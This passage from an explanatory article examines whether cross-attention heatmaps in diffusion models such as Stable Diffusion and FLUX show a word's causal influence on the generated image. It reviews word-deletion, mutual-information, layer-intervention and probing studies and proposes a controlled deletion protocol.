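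| Model | Maps from step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The maps from step 5 are almost as informative as those from step 10, so they can already help predict errors a fifth of the way through generation. In one example, the image lacked the building blocks requested in the prompt, and the early map for "building blocks" was diffuse. When the model generated too few objects, attention was typically concentrated in one area, and when it generated too many, the map often split into several weak patches.

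These correlations probably overstate how well the method would rank an ordinary batch of pictures. Cui and colleagues selected test pictures to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. Some prompts are also harder than others, and a network could do well by recognising difficult prompts from their maps.

The seed-selection test reduces the second concern, because it compares pictures from the same prompt. For each prompt, the network chose the most promising of ten seeds after a few steps. On SDXL, the average ImageReward rose from 0.71 for random seeds to 0.82 for the chosen ones. On FLUX.1-dev, it rose only from 1.02 to 1.06, so much of that model's strong correlation may come from differences between prompts.

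### Separating a warning from an explanation

An early map can predict a failure without contributing to it if something else causes both. The unfinished picture is an obvious candidate, since the queries are computed from its features. If the initial noise leads to a layout with no room for a coaster, those features may match "coaster" poorly everywhere, and the finished picture will also lack one. The layout would then be the cause of both the diffuse map and the missing coaster.

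Cui and colleagues' results fit this possibility. Their network reached a rank correlation of 0.61 with self-attention maps, compared with 0.76 with cross-attention maps, so much of the information about quality is available elsewhere in the model. A network trained on the unfinished picture would be a useful comparison. If it predicted quality as well as the one trained on cross-attention maps, there would be little reason to think those maps had a special role.

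Training data can also cause both the map and the failure. Jeong and Lee fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 120 photographs of a landmark, with the photographs more alike in some sets than in others. They then prompted the fine-tuned models for the landmark together with a second object, such as a fountain. The landmark tended to dominate more when the training photographs were more alike, and this trend was statistically clear in five of the six combinations of landmark and model. Since fine-tuning changed the whole U-Net, it could have strengthened the landmark through its value vectors as well as its attention weights.

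To find out whether the maps contribute to a failure, researchers have to change them. Attend-and-Excite comes close, and its results are impressive. In a study with 65 people, between 77% and 91% of choices favoured its pictures over those from three other methods, depending on the type of prompt. But the method doesn't alter the attention weights directly. It calculates how the noisy latent image would have to change for the neglected word to get more attention, and then changes the latent image:

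$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \max_s\big(1 - \max_i A_{is}\big)$$

Here *s* runs over the subjects in the prompt and *i* over the image positions. If this step makes part of the latent image more like a frog, that change may be why the frog appears, and the higher attention may be only a side effect.

Jeong and Lee used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures for all 300 dominance prompts, with three seeds each, and rescaled the attention weights for the two concepts during the early steps.

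| Change to the early attention weights | Average dominance score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.08 |
| Reduce attention to the dominant concept | 78.73 |
| Increase attention to the other concept | 77.29 |
| Both | 74.76 |

Each change lowered the score, as expected, but both together lowered it by only 5.32 points, which left it far above the threshold of 36. Jeong and Lee call this preliminary evidence that the early imbalance plays a role. A stronger rescaling might have lowered the score further, or the dominant concept may affect the picture mostly in other ways, such as through its value vectors or the end-of-text tokens.

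Jeong and Lee also intervened on single heads by multiplying the scores before the softmax by 0.00001, which gives every token nearly the same weight and so flattens that head's map for every word. Flattening at least one head produced a clearly different picture with a dominance score below 36 for 45.3% of the prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12.0% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. These figures are hard to interpret because they tried every head and counted a prompt as a success if any one worked. Up to three of the ten original pictures for each prompt could already be at or below 36, so a few successes might come from changes that had the same effect as a new seed.

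Both experiments lack a matched control. For a prompt and seed that produce an image without the coaster, a researcher could increase the early attention to "coaster" in one run and make an equally large change to another word's weights in a second run. The latent image at the first altered step, the value vectors and all other settings would be the same in both runs. If the coaster appeared more often after the change to its own weights, low attention would be part of the reason for its absence. If it appeared equally often in both runs, changing the "coaster" weights would have had no more effect than a general disturbance.

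The reverse experiment would test whether a diffuse map causes an object to disappear. The researcher would start with a picture that contains a coaster and spread the early weights for "coaster" evenly over the picture without changing their average. In a separate run, the researcher would do the same for another word. If the coaster vanished mainly in the first case, its location in the early maps would affect the image as well as how a person reads the heatmap.

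## Testing whether the word changed the image

The most direct way to test whether "hat" influenced a picture is to delete the word, generate the picture again from the same seed and look for differences. Researchers use the same kind of leave-one-out test on text classifiers. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used word deletion on 100 photographs and checked how well the changes were predicted by the DAAM heatmap and by a map of how much information a word gives about each part of the picture.

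### Measuring the information in a word

The second map shows conditional mutual information, which is the information a word gives about the image beyond what the rest of the prompt already gives. Kong and colleagues calculate it from the model's own noise predictions. For "hat" in a finished picture, the method works like this:

1. Add noise to the picture.
2. Have the network predict the noise, using the full prompt.
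3. Have it predict the same noise again, using the prompt without "hat".
4. Square the difference between the two predictions at every position.
5. Repeat this at many noise levels and add up the results.

Write *x* for the picture, *w* for the word, *c* for the rest of the prompt, and α for the noise level (the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio). With $x_\alpha$ for the noisy picture and $\hat\epsilon$ for the predicted noise, the value at position *j* is:

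$$i_j(x; w \mid c) = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c, w)\big)_j^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

This formula follows from an exact link between how well an ideal network can remove noise from a picture and how probable the picture is:

$$-\log p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\|^2\,d\alpha + \text{constant}$$

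Writing the same equation with *w* in the prompt and subtracting it removes the constant:

$$\log p(x \mid c, w) - \log p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c, w)\|^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

A word is therefore informative to the extent that it reduces the error in predicting the noise. The error without the word equals the error with the word plus the difference between the two predictions:

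$$\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c) = \big(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c, w)\big) + \big(\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c, w) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid c)\big)$$

Squaring this gives the two squared lengths and a cross term. For an ideal network, the cross term averages to zero, because the network could have used any pattern left in its errors to predict better. The reduction in error then equals the squared difference between the predictions. A squared length is a sum over positions, so each position contributes a share, and these shares make up the map.

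The two versions agree on average but can differ for a single picture. The error reduction can be negative, which means the word makes that picture less likely. The squared difference can't be negative and varies less from one noise sample to the next, so Kong and colleagues use it for their maps. They point out that a real network isn't ideal, so they can't guarantee that their estimate is an upper or lower bound.

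The method uses no attention weights, so it works for both U-Nets and joint-attention models. With 100 noise levels and one noise sample at each, it needs 200 network predictions, the same number needed to generate two images with 50 steps each and classifier-free guidance.

### When the rest of the prompt is enough

Kong and colleagues tested a photograph of a turboprop airplane. The information map for "airplane" barely marks the plane, because the caption also contains "turboprop" and the network predicts almost the same noise without "airplane". When they measured the information in "airplane" without the rest of the caption, the map highlighted the plane.

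Another caption describes a woman in a hospital bed. DAAM's heatmap for "bed" highlights the bed, but deleting the word had no effect on the picture, because the model puts a woman in a hospital on a bed anyway. The conditional mutual information for "bed" was low, which correctly predicted this result. The heatmap locates the bed correctly, but it doesn't show that the word influenced the image.

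Words that aren't concrete nouns seem to overlap with the rest of the prompt in this way much more often. Across the 100 photographs, the information in an object's name alone had a correlation of 0.89 with its conditional information. Kong and colleagues also tested 70 verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and other such words. For these, the correlation was only 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero. Deleting one of these words may often change the image very little, even when its heatmap looks reasonable.

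### The word-omission experiment

For their main test, Kong and colleagues picked ten kinds of labelled object at random and ten COCO photographs of each, all with captions that named the object. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 in reverse to find the noise that reproduces each photograph, then generated the picture again from that noise with the object's name removed from the caption. With the full caption, this procedure almost always closely reproduced the original, so it gives a stable baseline.

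They measured the change as the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two pictures. They then compared this change with both maps. For the whole-image comparison, they added up the values in each map and checked whether higher totals went with larger changes. For the pixel comparison, they correlated the map with the change within each picture and averaged the correlations.

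| Correlation with the change in the picture | Conditional mutual information | DAAM heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.34 (± 0.010) | 0.24 (± 0.011) |
| Individual pixels | 0.27 (± 0.002) | 0.21 (± 0.002) |

Conditional mutual information did better on both, but neither measure predicts the changes well. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation between pictures, and 0.24 for about 6%. The whole-image result is also less certain than it appears in the table. With 100 pictures, the sampling error for correlations of this size is about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap between the two measures. The margins of error in the table are far smaller, so they probably don't include the variation that comes from using different photographs.

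The whole-image comparison also puts DAAM at a disadvantage, because a word's total attention depends on how much attention goes to the start-of-text token. The pixel comparison avoids most of this problem, since it only uses differences within one word's heatmap. DAAM's average correlation of 0.21 in the pixel comparison shows that its heatmaps contain some information about where deleting a word will change the picture, but this is low for a map that people use to show where those changes will occur.

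When Kong and colleagues instead tested how well the maps outlined objects, DAAM scored highest. This test used 6,927 photo-caption pairs, and the table gives mIoU out of 100.

| Method | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 34.52 | 34.90 | 35.35 |
| Conditional mutual information | 32.31 | 33.24 | 33.63 |
| Both combined | 42.46 | 42.71 | 42.84 |
| Marking the whole picture | 14.94 | 14.94 | 14.94 |

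The information maps concentrate on distinctive details, such as an elephant's tusks, and can also mark things outside the object, such as a plane's vapour trail. Both are reasonable for a measure of information, but they lower the overlap with the object's outline. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse depending on whether the test measures location or influence.

The combined method did much better than either method alone, but the gain may come from the noise levels it uses rather than from the two maps complementing each other. According to the appendix, the combined method still collects attention maps, but at the noise levels used for the information estimate. DAAM scored 37.89 with a single step on an almost noiseless photograph, higher than with 200 steps, which also suggests that the choice of noise level matters.

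Both maps did badly when deleting or replacing one word changed the whole picture. In one such case, the pixel correlation was 0.25 for conditional mutual information and −0.21 for attention. In a case where the change stayed local, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.77. Kong and colleagues conclude that low conditional information is a good sign that deleting a word will do little, but high information doesn't show where the image will change. The "bed" example shows that DAAM's maps can't be used to predict when deleting a word will do little.

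### Redundant and synergistic words

Conditional mutual information treats the rest of the prompt as a single block, so it can't show which other word made "bed" unnecessary. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, extend the method to pairs of words. They divide the information that two words give about a pixel into four parts:

$$i(w_1, w_2; x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundancy *r* is the information that either word gives by itself, and the synergy *s* is the information that the words give only in combination. The terms $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the information that only the first word or only the second word gives. For "queen" and "crown", the redundancy map marks the crown and the face. "Bat" and "baseball" have high synergy, because "baseball" makes the bat a piece of sports equipment instead of an animal.

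If two words are redundant, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes the image a lot. A test that deletes one word at a time would then show no influence for either word. If the words are synergistic, deleting either one removes the part of their effect that needs both, so the two separate effects can add up to more than the effect of deleting both.

Zawar and colleagues also used redundancy to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and scaled the redundancy values to between 0 and 1. "Doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" scored 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". They interpret a large gap between the two scores as bias. It would be easy to check this interpretation by deleting the gender words. If they are right, deleting "male" from a prompt for a male doctor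 should change the picture less than deleting "female" from a prompt for a female doctor.

The division has a weakness that conditional mutual information doesn't share, because it needs the probability of each word. Zawar and colleagues get these probabilities from BERT, a language model that plays no part in making the picture. Write $h_k$ for the negative logarithm of word *k*'s probability and $i_k$ for the information it gives alone. The redundancy is then:

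$$r = \min(h_1, h_2) - \min(h_1 - i_1,\; h_2 - i_2)$$

In an invented example, the words give 3 and 4 units of information separately and 6 together, and $h_1$ is 5. The table shows what happens if BERT considers the second word more likely, which lowers $h_2$ from 8 to 5.

| | $h_2 = 8$ | $h_2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 3 | 4 |
| Unique to the first word | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to the second word | 1 | 0 |
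| Synergy | 2 | 3 |

The image model's predictions are the same in both columns, but redundancy and synergy both rise, and one word's unique information becomes negative. The maps are therefore more useful for finding pairs of words to delete than as a final measure of how the words interact.

### How a word's effect spreads

Small changes to a prompt can alter the whole picture because a word's effect spreads beyond the regions where the word received attention. Tang and colleagues justify enlarging the maps by where features are located, which doesn't show that the features' effects stay there.

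Suppose the word "hat" changes the features at one position. Convolution layers combine each position with its neighbours, so a typical 3 × 3 convolution spreads the change one position further in every direction. On a 16 × 16 grid, three of these layers can spread it 96 pixels across a 512-pixel-wide picture. A single self-attention layer can carry it from one corner of the picture to the opposite corner. All of this can happen within one denoising step.

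The sampler then passes the altered latent image to the next step, where the network computes new queries from it and uses them for every word. The effect of "hat" at one step can therefore change the weights for "monkey" at the next. Part of the influence of "hat" then reaches the picture through the weights for "monkey", and the heatmap for "hat" doesn't include it.

Classifier-free guidance makes the two pictures diverge faster. When the latent image is the same in both runs, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the difference between the network's predictions for the prompts with and without "hat" by 7.5 before it reaches the sampler. Over dozens of steps, even a small initial difference can change the layout.

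Conditional mutual information avoids this build-up because it starts from the same finished picture at every noise level. This makes the measure stable, but it also leaves out how the word's effect spreads from one step to the next. The squared difference measures what the word adds to each prediction, not what the picture would have become without it.

Researchers can see how the word's effect spreads by saving the latent image after every step, with and without the word, and plotting the difference. Both runs start from identical noise, so any difference right after the first step comes from the changed prompt and from spread within one pass of the network. The plots for later steps show how the difference grows.

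### Tracing the change through layers and heads

Deleting a word shows whether it influenced the picture but not which parts of the network carried the influence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) try to identify those parts by recording cross-attention in Stable Diffusion while removing one word at a time with the seed fixed. For each head, they compare how the contributions divide among the tokens before and after the removal. A larger divergence gives the head a higher "spike score". They report systematic patterns in where tokens contribute, how the picture's content drifts, and which heads specialise.

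Removing the word changes the prompt directly, so the test can support a claim that the word influenced the image. The spike score is weaker evidence of how it did so. Removing any word frees its share of the softmax for other tokens, and once the two images differ, their queries differ too. A head can therefore score high because of a change that began elsewhere. Scores for removing a neutral word such as "a" would show how much divergence to expect from any removal.

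A researcher could test a head directly by copying its output from the run without the word into the run with the word. Li and colleagues use this kind of copying in their framework for joint-attention models, and they also change parts of the prompt and mask individual layers. They note that researchers still know relatively little about which heads causally affect generation in these models.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, intervene on whole layers. Their method, LocoGen, gives a changed prompt to a few adjacent cross-attention layers and the original prompt to the rest. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and two receive the prompt without the painter's name. If the style disappears, those two layers control it. The researchers tried every group of adjacent layers and used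 CLIP to find the one with the largest effect. The table gives the first layer of that group.

| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |

"Facts" are things such as who the British monarch is. The groups contain two or three layers in the Stable Diffusion models and three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers in SDXL. In a check of 132 pairs of pictures, five evaluators confirmed the expected change 92.58% of the time.

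In DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, the controlling layers instead depended on the prompt, even within one category. They started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. A result for one model or fact may therefore not carry over to another.

LocoGen provides good evidence that cross-attention carries a word's influence and that a few layers can matter far more than the rest, although DAAM weights them all equally. In the Van Gogh example, the style disappeared even though the painter's name still reached all the other layers. But LocoGen can't test the heatmap itself, because changing the prompt in the chosen layers alters both the keys and the value vectors. The style could have disappeared with the attention weights almost unchanged, much as the shovel turned from rusty to wooden with its maps fixed.

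Some evidence also suggests that the maps follow real effects. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) examines how often a concept appears in the final image when it is added to the prompt at different denoising steps. In SDXL, the concept's heatmap was often stronger and more focused for steps where insertion tended to succeed, and weaker or more diffuse where it tended to fail. All the heatmaps share one brightness scale, so separate scaling does not explain these differences.

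The comparison relies on looking at examples, though. Each heatmap also includes the late steps, when a successfully inserted object is already in the image and can attract attention. Using only the maps from just after the insertion would better test whether attention predicts success.

### Details the prompt leaves open

Some of what a viewer wants explained doesn't come from any particular word. For "a photo of flowers", the model has to choose a colour, and the heatmap for "flowers" can't explain why the petals are red. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied such choices by generating pictures of people from prompts that didn't mention gender, age or race. They labelled the pictures with a separate classifier, then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict those labels from the features after each layer of the network.

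In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for gender were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and they were most accurate near the middle of the U-Net. Gender, when the prompt left it unspecified, was therefore easiest to read from features that cross-attention maps don't show.

A probe can find information in a layer that didn't produce it, because earlier layers may have put it there. The conference abstract of *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* describes the method as finding the layers "causally responsible" for the choice. The longer paper refers instead to the layers with the highest "attribute separability", which fits the probes better.

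Zaleska and colleagues also intervened by shifting the features of two to four self-attention layers along the direction that a probe learned. They measured bias as the distance between the mix of people in the pictures and a reference mix.

| Attribute | Original model | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.087 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.133 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.266 |

If the reference for gender is an equal split, the first row corresponds to a change from about 90% of one gender to about 56%. The score for how well the pictures matched their prompts hardly changed. Intervening in the selected layers can clearly change these attributes, but showing that self-attention normally determines them would require a comparison with equally strong interventions in other layers.

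A generated image can include details that the prompt doesn't specify, such as a person's gender. If "doctor" produces a man, the heatmap for "doctor" may cover him accurately, but it has no separate part for his gender. Adding "female" to the prompt would show whether the model can draw a female doctor, and running the original prompt with more seeds would show how often it draws a man by default.

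### Running the test on a heatmap

Tang and colleagues gave the cost of gradients and the instability of the pictures as reasons for not testing influence directly.

Running a separate backward pass for each pixel is impractical, because a 512 × 512 picture has 262,144 pixels. Deleting a word takes only one extra picture per seed and shows the change in every pixel at once. Forward-mode differentiation also avoids the separate backward passes, since it calculates how all pixels respond to a small change in one word's vector in a single pass through the generation steps. But the response to a very small change may not predict what happens when the word is missing.

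If deleting any word rearranges the picture, a large change after deleting "hat" isn't evidence about "hat" in particular. The test therefore needs to compare deleting "hat" with deleting a neutral word, across many seeds. It is still worth running, because this instability is part of how the model responds to its prompt.

Take the eight-word prompt "a small monkey with a red hat walking". Deleting each word in turn for 20 seeds takes 160 pictures, plus 20 originals, for a total of 180. The test works as follows:

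1. Choose the prompt, seeds, settings and measures in advance. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so fix that noise too.
2. Generate the 20 original pictures and save every word's heatmap. Mark the area that each heatmap predicts will change.
3. Generate all 20 pictures again without "hat", then do the same for each of the other words.
4. Use the deletion of the second "a" as the neutral control.
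5. Swap each content word for another of the same kind, such as "hat" for "scarf". With five content words, this adds 100 pictures.
6. Compare every altered picture with the original from the same seed.

Deleting the second "a" is a demanding control because it changes the vectors CLIP's encoder produces for "red", "hat", "walking" and the end-of-text tokens, while deleting "hat" leaves the vector for "red" unchanged. If deleting "hat" still changes the picture more than deleting "a", general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. Swaps are useful because they keep the number of words the same. Kong and colleagues used pairs such as "dog" and "cat" or "bear" and "elephant". Replacing "hat" with a near-synonym, such as "cap", gives a second control without moving the other words.

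No single measure of change is enough. Pixel differences show where the pictures differ, but they can be large when an object has only moved slightly. Adding LPIPS and CLIP alignment helps, and *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for interpreting text-to-image models, lists them as separate measures. Both are necessary because suppressing attention sinks produced visibly different pictures that matched their prompts equally well. The most direct test is to ask people who don't know which prompt produced which picture whether the monkey still has a hat.

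To test the heatmap as well as the word, calculate how concentrated the change is inside the marked area *M*. With $d_j$ for the difference at pixel *j* and *N* for the number of pixels:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} d_j^2 \,\big/\, \sum_j d_j^2}{|M| / N}$$

A value of 1 means the marked area changed no more than its size would predict. The next table uses invented numbers and the area marked by the heatmap for "hat".

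| Deleted word | Share of the change inside the area | Area's share of the picture | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The value of 1.5 for "a" shows that this part of the picture changes easily whatever word one deletes, so the value for "hat" should be compared with 1.5, not 1. A second check is to calculate *R* for deleting "hat" using the area from the "monkey" heatmap. If that value is just as high, the heatmap for "hat" isn't specific to its word.

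These comparisons should be made seed by seed. If "hat" and "a" had equal effects, "hat" would have the larger effect in at least 15 of 20 seeds only about 2% of the time. Someone who tests seven words against the control should set a higher threshold, because there is a greater chance that at least one word passes by luck. Any one word would reach 17 of 20 or more by chance about 0.1% of the time.

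If deleting "hat" has no more effect than deleting "a", the word may have done nothing, or another word in the prompt may have made it redundant. Deleting words in pairs can test for redundancy, but eight words form 28 pairs, and testing them all would take another 560 pictures. It makes more sense to test only the pairs likely to be redundant, such as "bed" and "hospital".

If deleting either "hat" or "a" changes the whole picture, a gentler test is to start from an existing picture and its recovered noise, as Kong and colleagues did. Another is to keep the full prompt for the first few steps and delete the word only after the layout has formed, though this misses any effect the word had during those steps.

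Even a clear result from this protocol is evidence only that the word influenced the image. To show how it did so, we would also need to apply the flattening experiment proposed for "coaster" to the "hat" weights.
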